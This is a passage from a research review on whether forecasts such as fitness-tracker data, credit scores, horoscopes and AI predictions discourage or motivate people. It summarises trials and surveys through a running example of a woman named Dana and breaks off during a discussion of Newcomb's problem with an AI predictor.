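In trials, people given activity trackers walked more than people who weren't, which suggests that wearing a tracker doesn't generally discourage people. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 randomized trials with 4,148 people aged 60 or over who had a health condition such as diabetes or heart disease. Around the end of the programmes, people with trackers walked 1,671 more steps a day than people who received little or no intervention (interval 1,113 to 2,229). At about 12 months, the difference was 1,838 steps (980 to 2,696). Both differences are more than double the 775 steps that the reviewers consider clinically important.

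Hamdani and colleagues consider the first figure very uncertain, partly because results varied so much between trials. They have moderate confidence in the 12-month figure, although it comes from only six trials. The effects at six months and two years remain uncertain. A broader analysis of 51 systematic reviews, described in the August 2026 review *Digital health solutions for chronic disease physical activity management*, reached a similar conclusion and found a median benefit of about 1,312 steps a day. But 72.5% of those reviews were of critically low quality, so their number adds less support than it seems to.

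The benefit is less clear for digital tools in general. Tabacchi and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of these tools and found a gain of 268 steps a day, which was not significant (interval −199 to 734), and about three more minutes a day of moderate to vigorous activity. Results were better when people used a wearable device or a combination of tools.

The tracker was the main intervention in only 14 of Hamdani's 44 trials, and the rest used it within a larger programme. Glisic and colleagues reviewed research on wrist-worn devices up to March 2025 and found that over 80% of the trials involved complex programmes. They too concluded that activity rises, but found limited and inconsistent effects on depression, anxiety and quality of life. Malaikah (2026), in *From data to action*, cites a meta-analysis in which programmes with added support, such as counselling and goal-setting, had effects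 about 50% larger than the device alone. Support seems to matter here as it does for genetic results, though the device alone still had some effect.

This may help explain why showing people their true step count did not lead them to walk more in Zahrt's experiment. The participants had no counsellor or programme of goals, and they were already more active than the average American. Malaikah also reports that people's engagement predictably declines once the novelty wears off.

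The trials are good evidence against the idea that tracking in general makes people passive, but they provide little evidence about readiness scores. Many of Hamdani's trials used simple pedometers, which make no predictions. A step count also rises as soon as Dana starts walking, so she can see that her actions have an effect. Her readiness score, which she gets in the morning, depends mostly on how she slept, and she can do little to improve it before her run. Step counts may well encourage effort while low readiness scores discourage it. To find out, researchers would need to give some people a readiness score and others the same device without one, then record how often each group exercised.

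### Less enjoyment and too much effort

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the consumer researcher Jordan Etkin reported six experiments on measuring activities people do for pleasure, such as colouring, walking and reading. Measurement led people to do more of the activity but enjoy it less, and it made them less inclined to continue. Etkin argues that measurement draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel more like work.

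In the effort model, this makes exercise more of an effort without changing its benefits. Dana may walk further while the count interests her, but if she stops wearing the watch, she may walk less than she did before she got it because she no longer enjoys walking as much. A trial that ended while people were still wearing their trackers could easily miss this delayed effect. Etkin's participants received measurements rather than predictions. A forecast might have a similar effect by turning a run into a test of whether the watch was right, but the experiments do not show this.

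Some people become preoccupied with perfecting the sleep data from their wearable, which can make their sleep worse. This preoccupation is called *orthosomnia*. *Pyjamas, Polysomnography and Professional Athletes* reports that growing numbers of patients have sought treatment at sleep clinics because of concerns raised by their devices, and suggests that perfectionists may be especially prone to orthosomnia.

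Orthosomnia is almost the reverse of fatalism. Fatalists make too little effort because they underestimate their control, while people with orthosomnia overestimate theirs. Nobody can fall asleep by trying harder, and lying awake worrying about tomorrow's score makes sleep less likely. A lower sense of control might help people with orthosomnia, provided that they lost only the belief that they can produce a perfect score at will.

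It is unclear how often sleep trackers cause this. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* found that 2016 London Marathon runners who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that some of these runners were trying too hard to sleep well, or that inaccurate devices gave them a false impression of their sleep. But people who already sleep badly may be more likely to buy a tracker. Randomized trials are more reassuring about the average user. Malaikah cites a meta-analysis, covering 1,608 people, in which programmes that used wearables reduced sleep disturbance by 0.37 standard deviations. Those programmes included elements such as coaching and goal-setting, so the result may not apply to anxious sleepers who use a tracker without that support.

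## Do credit scores motivate people or discourage them?

Dana's credit score, unlike her readiness score, affects her even if she never looks at it, because lenders use this forecast of repayment to decide whether to lend to her and how much to charge her.

The best-known American credit score is the FICO Score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates from credit bureaus' records. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, list the factors in the score: payment history (35%), length of credit history (15%), outstanding debt, the mix of credit, and applications for new credit. The exact formula is secret, but the main ways to raise a score, such as paying on time and owing less, are well known. Some steps are very easy. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, notes that joining the electoral roll can raise a person's score, though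 some people may not know this.

A credit score should therefore be a more encouraging forecast than a polygenic score, because Dana can improve her credit score by paying her bills on time for long enough, whereas her polygenic score stays the same however much she walks.

### Predictions that other people act on

A low credit score can also reduce Dana's real control. Homonoff and colleagues report that American landlords and employers often consult credit reports. When they wrote, Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, required a score of at least 620 for most fixed-rate loans. Fong and Hunter (2021) calculate in *Can Facing the Truth Improve Outcomes?* that even a 20-point drop can add 0.2 percentage points to a mortgage rate, or $8,640 over the 30 years of a $200,000 loan. That is $24 a month, so falling below a lender's minimum can matter much more than paying the higher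 rate.

Suppose Dana wants a mortgage in six months, her bank requires a score of 620, and paying every bill on time until then would add 15 points (an invented figure). If her score is 610, the effort gets her the mortgage. If it is 560, the bank will refuse her whether or not she pays on time, so p0 and p1 in the effort model are equal for this mortgage. If she feels that she can't get it in time, she is right. Paying on time would still save her late fees and help with a later application.

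Lenders' reactions also make it hard to study how scores affect borrowers. When people with low scores later miss payments, the scores may have been accurate. They may also have been self-fulfilling, either because lenders charged those people more or because the people saw their scores and became discouraged. To isolate the effect of seeing a score, researchers need to vary whether borrowers see their scores while lenders keep using them as before.

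### An experiment with 400,000 borrowers

Homonoff and colleagues came close to doing this with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student loan company. The borrowers were 25 years old on average, and just over half were still studying. In June 2015 Sallie Mae began showing all its customers their FICO Scores on its website. About 90% of the borrowers, chosen at random, also received quarterly emails about the scores, and the rest received none.

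The emails briefly described the FICO Score, notified borrowers that an updated score was available, and included a login link. For privacy reasons, they did not contain the score. Borrowers who logged in saw their score on a scale of possible scores, beside two "reason codes", short phrases naming the main factors behind it, such as "Number of accounts with delinquency". Some borrowers' early emails also described the economic consequences of a low score or mentioned that their peers were building good credit, but these additions made no significant difference.

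In the first year, 48% of the emailed borrowers opened at least one email and 21.4% viewed their score on the site. Some borrowers who received no emails also viewed their scores, so the emails raised the share who did so by about 8 percentage points. The table shows the effects after one year, both for everyone who was sent the emails and for those who viewed their score because of them.

| Outcome | Effect of being sent the emails | Estimated effect of viewing the score |
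|---|---|---|
| Any payment 30 or more days late in the past six months | −0.7 percentage points | −9.0 percentage points |
| FICO Score | +0.7 points | +8.2 points |
| Score above 620 | +0.4 percentage points | +5.1 percentage points |

The middle column comes directly from the random assignment. Among borrowers who got no emails, 17.5% had a late payment, so a drop of 0.7 percentage points means about 4% fewer people paid late. For the last column, Homonoff and colleagues assumed that the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores. On that assumption, the whole effect comes from the extra 8 in every 100 borrowers who looked, so the effect on each of them must be about 12 times as large.

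The assumption is questionable, because an email from a lender may remind people to pay their bills even if they never log in. Homonoff and colleagues also sent another 37,393 borrowers only the first three emails. A year after the emails stopped, this group's late payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of borrowers who were still receiving them. Repeated reminders therefore seem unnecessary, but the first few emails could still have prompted some people to set up automatic payments. A fall of 9 points would cut late payments roughly in half, which is a large effect to expect from visiting a web page. The 0.7-point drop is small but much better supported.

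The benefit was concentrated among borrowers with fairly low scores. Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points in the second-lowest tenth, whose scores had started between 600 and 638, and by an average of 0.4 points in the other nine tenths. The lowest tenth benefited much less than the group just above it. Some of these borrowers may have felt that their position was hopeless, but they were also further behind on their payments. Two thirds of their overdue accounts were at least 90 days late, compared with a third in the next group up, and someone who can't afford to pay won't pay more reliably after seeing a score. The estimated effect on late payments was slightly favourable even in the lowest tenth, so there is no sign that the emails led these borrowers as a group to give up.

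A survey a year into the experiment suggests that the emails helped by making people aware of their scores rather than by teaching them how to improve their credit. Among borrowers who had not received the emails, 51.5% knew roughly what their score was, and the share was 7.1 percentage points higher among those who had. Recipients were also 3.4 points less likely to overestimate their score, while underestimates hardly changed. They knew no more than the others about how to improve their credit, but most people already knew this. For all but one of the behaviours in the survey, over 90% of those who had received no emails could tell whether it was good or bad for their credit.

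Some of this news was unwelcome, yet borrowers became slightly more reliable on average. The effort model can explain why bad news helped. If Dana wrongly believes her score is comfortably high, she has little reason to worry about one late payment. Once she learns that it is just above her bank's minimum, she can see that a late payment could lead the bank to refuse her the mortgage, and she already knows she can avoid that by paying on time.

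The survey evidence is limited, though, because only 3,511 people responded, fewer than 1% of those invited. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that better knowledge of one's score explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payments. The estimate relies on a correlation among people who received no emails, and careful people may be more likely both to know their scores and to pay on time.

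The improvement in late payments was largest 12 to 15 months after the first email and was no longer statistically significant after two years, although the small gain in scores lasted. Nobody asked the borrowers whether they felt more or less in control of their finances, so the experiment is evidence only about behaviour.

### Looking away after bad news

People can respond to a discouraging forecast by not looking at the next one. Psychologists call this information avoidance, which means preventing or delaying learning available information that one might not want. For example, some people take an HIV test and never return for the result, and investors check their holdings less often when the stock market falls. In Witte's terms, avoiding information is a way of controlling fear instead of danger.

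Fong and Hunter studied information avoidance on a website that gives users a free credit report each month they log in. Most users had poor credit. In a random sample of 969,254 people, the average score was 598, compared with a national average of 673. After receiving their first report, 38% never came back. People who started with lower scores tended to return less often, although they had the most to gain from improving their scores.

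Avoidance may not explain all of this, because someone who loses her job may see her score fall and also have less time for websites. To separate avoidance from other causes like this, Fong and Hunter used people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A fall from 501 to 499 looks worse than one from 502 to 500, though both are two points and the people are probably very similar. If bad news itself puts people off, the first kind of fall should keep more of them away.

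A falling score made people only slightly less likely to check again. Among people with scores near a multiple of 100, about 66% checked again the next month. A fall lowered that chance by about 2 percentage points, or by 3.7 if it also changed the score's first digit. Part of that extra drop may have nothing to do with bad news, because people whose scores rose past a multiple of 100 were also less likely to return, by 0.8 points. The test doesn't explain why 38% left after one report, since they had not yet seen their score change on the site. Many of them may have got what they came for or lost interest, as people do with fitness trackers.

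Fong and Hunter also estimated how viewing a report changed a person's score at least two months later. The company regularly tested different versions of its emails on randomly chosen users, so Fong and Hunter could compare people who received more persuasive invitations to log in with people who received less persuasive ones. Viewing a report raised scores by 9 points among people whose scores had been steady or rising (the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 5 to 13), but lowered them by 23 points among people whose scores had been falling (about 10 to 37).

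This is the most worrying result in the research on credit scores because it suggests that the same report can encourage people who are doing well and set back people who are doing badly. Hunter argues in *Does checking your credit score help or hurt?* (2022), a press release about the study, that people who avoid seeing a bad score again may be better able to concentrate on improving it. A 23-point drop could also reduce a person's real control by pushing her score below a lender's minimum.

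But the study doesn't show that these people gave up. The data include their scores but not their reasons, and Fong and Hunter acknowledge that they can't tell avoidance from demotivation when people stop checking. The site also recommends loans and credit cards, so some people may have responded to a falling score by borrowing more. That would be a mistake, but it wouldn't mean they had given up. Applications for credit made up only 0.28% of actions on the site, though even a small number could matter if people with falling scores made most of them.

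The estimate is also less secure than Homonoff's. Fong and Hunter could see a person's score only if that person logged in again. They filled in the missing scores under different assumptions and got similar results, but that cannot fully solve the problem. The estimate applies only to people who had already checked their scores at least twice and whom an email could persuade to look again. Some of the more detailed results are also hard to reconcile. For example, among people in the lowest third whose scores had been steady or rising, viewing apparently lowered their scores by 4 points in total but raised them by 5 points a month.

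Homonoff and colleagues had credit records for everyone, including people who never logged in, and their main result doesn't depend on assumptions about how the emails worked. Their average result could still hide harm to borrowers whose scores were falling, because they grouped people by how high their scores were, not by whether the scores were rising or falling. Sallie Mae's borrowers received an email about their score every three months, while the people in Fong and Hunter's email tests received about one email a day from the website.

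### Effort spent on protecting a score

Homonoff and colleagues had data only on what lenders report to credit bureaus. They warn that people might look after their scores at the expense of things missing from that data, such as savings, and research in Britain suggests that some people do.

In July 2025, Britain's Centre for Responsible Credit (CfRC) published findings from interviews with thirty borrowers on low to median incomes. More than two thirds checked their credit scores at least once a month, often after an email or app notification. Some judged their financial decisions by the score, and it affected their self-esteem. Half of the borrowers had been in financial difficulty during the previous year, yet none reported defaulting on their credit agreements. CfRC suspects that some kept up their credit repayments by falling behind on household bills.

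Borrowers with past debt problems questioned why their defaults should still count against them, when most had followed events such as losing a job or falling ill. Some had since become much more cautious about credit, so their scores may have overstated the risk of lending to them. These borrowers could do little about the original cause and could not erase the record, so they were at least partly right to feel that they had limited control over their scores.

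Many of the thirty also believed that the best way to improve a score was to take out more credit and use it regularly. Half felt that the companies providing their scores encouraged them to take on more debt. Those companies also earn money as credit brokers, so they gain when someone who came to check a score applies for a loan. The score may prompt people to act, but in a way that benefits the company more than the borrower.

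Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this is, so CfRC then surveyed a representative sample of more than 3,400 adults on low to middle incomes. CfRC's *Credit score marketing needs urgent reform* (January 2026) reports that 32% of borrowers had cut day-to-day spending to preserve their scores. Just over half of all respondents had received suggestions or offers of credit from their score provider, and 43% of those who received them had acted on them. About a fifth of those who acted saw their overall debt increase within six months, and a similar share experienced stress or anxiety.

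People who checked their scores more often were more likely to have cut back on essentials, even after CfRC accounted for age, income and housing. Frequent checking may make people anxious about small changes, or people already worried about money may check more often. The same caution applies to the debts, because people who accept an offer of credit may already have been short of money.

The borrowers believed that their actions affected their scores, and some went without essentials to protect their scores, which does not resemble fatalism. But the score may have discouraged them from dealing with the debt itself, which would have been more useful. Three quarters said they would not ask their lender for help, largely because they were unsure whether seeking help or advice would harm their scores.

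There is much less evidence on whether scores make people feel in control. CU Times, a trade publication for American credit unions, reports a survey in which 71% of people who checked their scores at least monthly felt in control of their day-to-day finances, compared with about 54% of those who never checked. TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells score-monitoring services, commissioned the survey. But feeling in control could easily lead people to check more often, since they have less reason to dread looking. Fong and Hunter's finding that people checked less often after their scores fell supports this interpretation. The same objection applies to TransUnion's own data, in which customers who used its monitoring service improved their scores more often than those who did not.

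### What a lender must explain after a refusal

If Dana's bank refuses her a mortgage, she needs to know why before she can judge whether trying again is worth it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give their specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. A notice can give just "length of residence" as a reason. The CFPB also considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

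This duty has survived several recent policy changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance on applying the duty to complex algorithms, but the underlying law stayed in force. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the CFPB advised lenders in a circular of 5 May 2026 that they must still give specific, accurate reasons when they use machine learning. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, lists three major changes, which weaken protections against discrimination but do not affect the duty to give reasons.

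European law gives applicants a fuller explanation, though they may have to ask for it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit assessment. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*.

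The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets out more detailed rights for consumer credit. Its rules apply through national laws from 20 November 2026, and in France they cover agreements made from that date. An applicant assessed by automated processing can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review by a person. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay, explain how to contest the decision, and tell her if the assessment was automated. Where relevant, it must also refer her to debt advice.

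Neither the American rules nor the directive's article on credit assessments requires the lender to work out which changes would have reversed the refusal. Dana learns from "length of residence" what counted against her, but she can only wait, and she doesn't know how long. Some of the reason codes in Homonoff's experiment had the same weakness. At the start, 34% of borrowers had a code about late payments, which they could act on, but 30% received only codes that didn't directly suggest anything to do, such as "Length of time accounts have been established". Even so, the emails reduced late payments among borrowers whose codes gave them nothing to act on, probably because most people already knew they should pay on time.

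Reasons may be more useful when the lender's information is wrong. Just under half of the people CfRC interviewed had found errors in their credit reports, including accounts that belonged to someone else. If Dana's bank cites a missed payment on a card she has never owned, she knows what to dispute. She may still lose the flat while she waits for a correction, which interviewees who contacted their providers said took at least a month and sometimes several.

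## What do horoscopes show about predictions that have no basis?

Suppose Dana reads in her newspaper that people with her star sign will have a bad month for money. Unlike her credit score, the horoscope won't affect what lenders do, and it contains no information about her finances, so p0 and p1 in the effort model don't change. If she then puts off asking for a pay rise, it is probably because she at least half believes the forecast.

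Researchers can also isolate the effect of belief by giving people invented genetic results, but they usually have to reveal the deception within the hour. Astrology has had believers for many centuries, so researchers can look for its effects on large investments, and even on deaths, without deceiving anyone.

Horoscopes have done badly in tests, though astrologers would dispute that they are uninformative. The physicist Shawn Carlson published one of the best known tests in *Nature* in 1985. According to NZ Skeptics' *Belief in the Stars is not a Good Sign* (1989), thirty leading astrologers received people's horoscopes, each with three personality profiles, and had to pick the profile that belonged to the same person. They were right about a third of the time, as often as someone guessing would be. Carlson tested descriptions of character, not forecasts, but daily and monthly horoscope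 forecasts also failed when Fichten and Sunerton checked them in 1983.

### How many people consult horoscopes and act on them

In October 2024 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 9,593 adults in the United States. *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* (Rotolo, 2025) reports that 28% consulted astrology or a horoscope at least once a year, and 27% believed that the position of the stars and planets can affect people's lives. Belief was no higher than in 2017 (29%), despite much talk of an astrology boom. It was much more common among women under 50 (43%).

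Far fewer people say they act on horoscopes than read them. Pew grouped astrology with tarot cards and fortune tellers when it asked why people consult them and whether they rely on them for decisions. Twenty percent of adults said they consulted at least one of the three mostly for fun, and 10% mostly for helpful insights. Only 7% said they relied on them even a little when making major life decisions, and 1% said they relied on them a lot.

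The 7% may be too low. Pew asked about decisions only if people had said they wanted insights, so anyone who reads horoscopes for fun counts as not relying on them. People may also not notice that horoscopes influence their decisions, or may not want to admit it.

### Why baseless descriptions seem accurate

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept a vague description that fits almost anyone as an accurate account of themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in a classroom experiment, which he published in 1949 as *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*.

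Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Before learning that the sketches were identical, the students rated how well theirs revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was 4.26.

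On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. They rated the questionnaire 4.31, slightly higher than the sketch it had supposedly produced. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire 4. Forer concluded that once a description fits reasonably well, people also trust the method behind it without much thought.

According to In-Mind's *Horoscopes*, the French researcher Michel Gauquelin later sent people what he said was their own horoscope, and 90% felt that it matched their experience. Everyone had received the same horoscope, which he had drawn up from the birth data of a serial killer.

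Neither demonstration included a comparison group. Many of Forer's statements were true of most of his students, so the students were right to accept them, but they mistakenly treated the fit as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Dana could make the same mistake with any forecast, astrological or not, that comes with a flattering or familiar description of her. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) found that people who believed astrological predictions also tended to believe predictions that supposedly came from AI.

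The Barnum effect helps explain why people trust baseless forecasts, but Forer's students only rated a personality description and had no forecast to act on.

### Do people who believe in astrology feel less in control?

If the planets influence what happens to people, people presumably have less influence over it. We might therefore expect believers in astrology to have an external locus of control, and many studies since the 1970s have found that people who believe in the paranormal do.

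But other studies have found the opposite. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* cites several in which believers had a more internal locus of control, and one in which they had a stronger desire for control. The findings may conflict partly because "paranormal belief" covers too much. The term includes the belief that you can move objects with your mind, which implies an unusual amount of personal control, and the belief that planets cause your misfortunes, which doesn't.

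Research on horoscopes doesn't settle whether they erode people's sense of agency. Fichten and Sunerton studied 366 students and found that locus of control was unrelated to how often they read their horoscopes. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was a better predictor. In a blog post, Miles (2020) suggests that neurotic people may be drawn to astrology because they have a greater need for control.

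People can also believe in fate without being fatalists in this report's sense. *Does Believing in Fate Facilitate Active or Avoidant Coping?* examines fate control, the belief that fate determines events but people can find ways to soften its effects. People who hold this belief more strongly are more likely to read their horoscopes and to have a lucky number. On this view, Dana can treat a bad horoscope like a forecast of rain, as a warning of something she can't prevent but can prepare for.

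Even a consistent link between horoscopes and an external locus of control would not show that horoscopes caused it. People who already feel little control may look for predictions because a forecast makes life seem less random. The best-known evidence for this comes from six experiments that Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky published in *Science* in 2008. In one, some participants did a task and received feedback unrelated to their answers, to make them feel they lacked control. They then saw more images than other participants did in grainy pictures that contained none. In another, people who had recalled a situation they couldn't control were more likely to see a connection between a superstitious act and a later event.

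These findings have not held up well. In 2018 Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported a series of experiments in which reducing people's sense of control did not make them see more illusory patterns. Even if the original result were reliable, seeing shapes in visual noise is very different from consulting an astrologer.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed as well. Lower-income Americans in Pew's survey were more than twice as likely as upper-income ones to believe in astrology (37% against 16%), and a sizable gap remained after Pew accounted for differences such as age and education. People with less money usually have less control over their lives, but they also differ in other ways that Pew didn't measure. *Re-evaluation of the relationship between paranormal belief and perceived stress* found that traditional paranormal beliefs were associated with more distress and poorer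 coping, while New Age beliefs, which usually include astrology, were associated with neither.

The pandemic took a good deal of control away from almost everyone. *Pseudoscientific beliefs and psychopathological risks increase after COVID-19 social quarantine* reports a rise in such beliefs, although a quarantine changes much besides people's sense of control. *The Link Between COVID-19, Anxiety, and Religious Beliefs* tested more directly, in 280 people, whether a loss of control strengthens belief. How much control they felt over the crisis was unrelated to whether their religious beliefs had grown stronger (a correlation of 0.06). This result concerns religion rather than astrology, but the theory predicts that a loss of control would strengthen belief in both.

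### Invented horoscopes and fortunes

In *Good day for Leos*, Clobert, Van Cappellen and colleagues (2016) tested the effects of horoscopes by assigning people favourable or unfavourable ones in three experiments, with 195, 189 and 193 participants. Those who read a favourable horoscope interpreted ambiguous events more positively, did better on cognitive tasks and were more creative than those who read an unfavourable one. Miles adds that each experiment also had a neutral control group, and that readers of the favourable horoscope did better than this group too. If so, the good horoscopes may have helped people more than the bad ones harmed them.

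The effects were small, according to Miles, and with only about 65 people in each group, they may not hold up in larger studies. The effects on cognitive performance and creativity were stronger among people with a low internal locus of control. That makes sense, since people who think outside forces run their lives have more reason to take a horoscope seriously. But detecting a difference between subgroups takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect.

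These participants, like the runners who saw invented readiness reports, had already agreed to do the tasks, so the experiments can't show whether a bad horoscope would stop someone from starting them.

In *Positive fortune telling enhances men's financial risk taking*, Tan, van Prooijen and van Lange (2022) gave people a choice and also measured how much control they felt. In their laboratory experiment, 193 students entered details such as their birth date into a fortune-telling app. Everyone received a Barnum-style description ("reliable, charismatic and interesting"), to which the app randomly added a prediction of good luck with money, a prediction of poor luck, or nothing. After a distraction task, the students received 50 euro cents, which they could keep or bet on a 10% chance of winning 5 euros. Both options were worth 50 cents on average.

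Among students with a good fortune, 83% took the bet, compared with 72% of those with a neutral one and 66% of those with a bad one. But their feelings of control over their future did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.18). On average, the students rated their belief in fortune telling at only 22 out of 100, so many of those influenced may have been sceptics.

This result is tentative. The gap between good and neutral fortunes was barely statistically significant after Tan and colleagues adjusted for belief and gender, and without the adjustment it could easily be due to chance. The fortunes made no difference to how many imaginary lottery tickets the students said they would buy. When Tan and colleagues pooled this experiment with two online ones, they found that a good fortune increased financial risk-taking among men (0.33, interval 0.08 to 0.58) but not among women.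 They had not expected a gender difference.

Bad fortunes are more relevant to whether predictions make people passive, and their pooled effects on financial risk-taking were close to zero for both men and women. In the larger online experiment, with 441 people, a bleak forecast about money, talent and friendships also had no significant effect on general self-efficacy (confidence in handling problems of all kinds).

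One result hinted at fatalism. People who received the bleak forecast said they were more likely to take risks with their health and safety, such as driving without a seat belt. Someone who expects a miserable future might reasonably care less about protecting it. But the effect was small, Tan and colleagues hadn't predicted it, and they had tested several kinds of risk, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

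*Resisting temptation* (2013), a press release about research by Kim, Kulow and Kramer, reports that an unfavourable horoscope made people more impulsive or self-indulgent if they believed that fate can change. This is another response to bad news that resembles giving up. But if fatalism caused it, the effect should appear in people who think their fate is fixed, since they have more reason to stop trying.

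### Unlucky years

In the Chinese zodiac, each year belongs to one of 12 animals, so the animal of a person's birth year returns every 12 years. Tradition holds that these "zodiac years" bring that person bad luck. People can't choose when their zodiac years fall, and about a twelfth of the population is in one at any time. In *Superstition and risk-taking*, Fisman, Huang and colleagues (2022) used zodiac years as a natural experiment, in which chance or custom sorts people into groups roughly as a researcher's random assignment would.

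The researchers first analyzed about 60,000 responses to a Chinese household survey. Of the respondents, 46.5% said they were unwilling to take any risk with investments, and people in their zodiac year were about 2 percentage points more likely to say so. Caution rises steeply with age, but the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for age in several ways.

They then studied privately controlled companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2007 to 2019. In about three quarters of cases, the chairman also controlled the firm. About 18% of firms made an acquisition in an average year, but the chance was about 2 percentage points lower in the chairman's zodiac year. Spending on research and development also fell, by about 5% of its average level, and the firm's share price was slightly less volatile the following year.

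Two comparisons suggest that the chairman's beliefs were responsible. In state-owned firms, where the government controls major investments, the chairman's zodiac year made no significant difference. The chief executive's zodiac year also made no significant difference in private firms, where chief executives mostly run daily operations. Still, Fisman and colleagues had no data on what any chairman believed. The difference between private and state-owned firms was not significant for research spending, and superstitious investors could have contributed to the change in share prices.

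In Chinese tradition, the forecast also comes with advice to avoid financial risks during one's zodiac year. A chairman may follow this advice because it is the custom, or because he expects others to blame him if he ignores it and a deal goes wrong.

*The effects of superstition on firms' investment behavior* (Pham, 2024) reports a similar effect in Vietnam, where folk belief treats the ages from 49 to 53 as calamitous. Firms significantly reduced their investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, while their directors were in this age range. The effect was stronger in smaller firms, where one person's beliefs probably have more influence. However, Fisman and colleagues found no effect of the zodiac year on capital investment.

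A chairman who avoids acquisitions for a year is being passive in a sense, but he isn't a fatalist, because he presumably thinks he can avoid the bad luck by choosing when to act. Acquisitions rose above their usual level in the years just after the zodiac year, which suggests that some firms had only postponed them.

People also try to ward off the bad luck. Fisman and colleagues mention the custom of wearing red socks or underwear, often given by older relatives. Tradition recommends good deeds too, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a positive link between the zodiac year and charitable donations by Chinese listed firms from 2008 to 2020.

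### Ill-fated birth years and early death

The most dramatic claim about astrology is that it can kill. Chinese tradition links each birth year with one of five elements, and links the elements with parts of the body. Fire is linked with the heart, so heart disease is considered especially ominous for someone born in a fire year, such as 1937.

In 1993 David Phillips and two colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that belief in Chinese astrology seemed to shorten lives. They compared California death records from 1969 to 1990 for 28,169 Chinese Americans and more than 400,000 white Americans. Chinese Americans whose combination of birth year and disease was considered ill-fated in Chinese astrology died between 1.3 and 4.9 years earlier than other Chinese Americans with the same disease. White Americans with the same combinations did not die early, and the effect was larger among Chinese Americans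 with stronger ties to tradition. The Independent's *HEALTH / Second Opinion* presented the study as evidence that despair can lead to death.

If the finding were right, it would be the strongest evidence in this field that a baseless forecast can reduce people's real control over their lives. But Phillips and colleagues had to infer belief from ethnicity and signs of attachment to tradition, because death certificates don't record whether someone knew about the five elements or despaired because of them.

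In 2006 the economist Gary Smith re-examined the claim and found more basic problems. Phillips and colleagues had left out many diseases, which matters because researchers who can choose which diseases to count have many chances to find a pattern. Some of the diseases they included had only ambiguous links to birth years, and their statistical tests were indirect. When Smith ran a more complete analysis and added Californian deaths from 1960 to 1968 and from 1991 to 2002, which Phillips had not used, the original results did not replicate. Despair may still harm people who are ill, but these records are not good evidence that astrology does.

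Risk-taking is therefore the best-supported effect of baseless forecasts on behavior. Tan's gambling experiment used random assignment, and the research on Chinese firms shows a similar influence on decisions involving much more money. The research on locus of control shows only correlations between beliefs, and those are inconsistent. Tan and colleagues found no clear change in felt control after an invented fortune, though with about 64 students in each group they could have missed a small one.

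## What changes when the prediction comes from an AI?

The AI assistant's guess about which flat Dana will rent is the only one of her four forecasts that she can prove wrong in an afternoon, by signing for the other flat. The guess therefore takes away none of her real control, but it could still change how she chooses, for instance if she begins to suspect that the assistant already knows what she will do.

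Philosophers have argued about a similar situation since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who foresees people's choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado made the predictor an AI and let people play for real money. They ran four studies with a total of 1,305 participants, finishing in March 2026.

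### Two boxes and a sure dollar

A participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only B. Box A contains $1. She reads that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know what the AI predicted, and her choice can't change what is in box B.

| Her choice | AI predicted "only box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
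|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

If she uses causal reasoning, which considers only what her choice can bring about, she should take both boxes. The $3 is either in box B or it isn't, and in each column of the table she gets a dollar more by taking box A as well.

Evidential reasoning also considers what her choice indicates about the prediction. If the AI is usually right, people who take only box B will usually find $3 in it, while people who take both will usually leave with $1. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. Taking only box B is then worth 3p dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p). The first is larger when p is more than two thirds. (In the best-known version of the puzzle, the sure box contains $1,000 and the other may contain $1 million, so p need only exceed 50.05%. Naito and Shirado used smaller prizes so that they could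 afford to pay them.)

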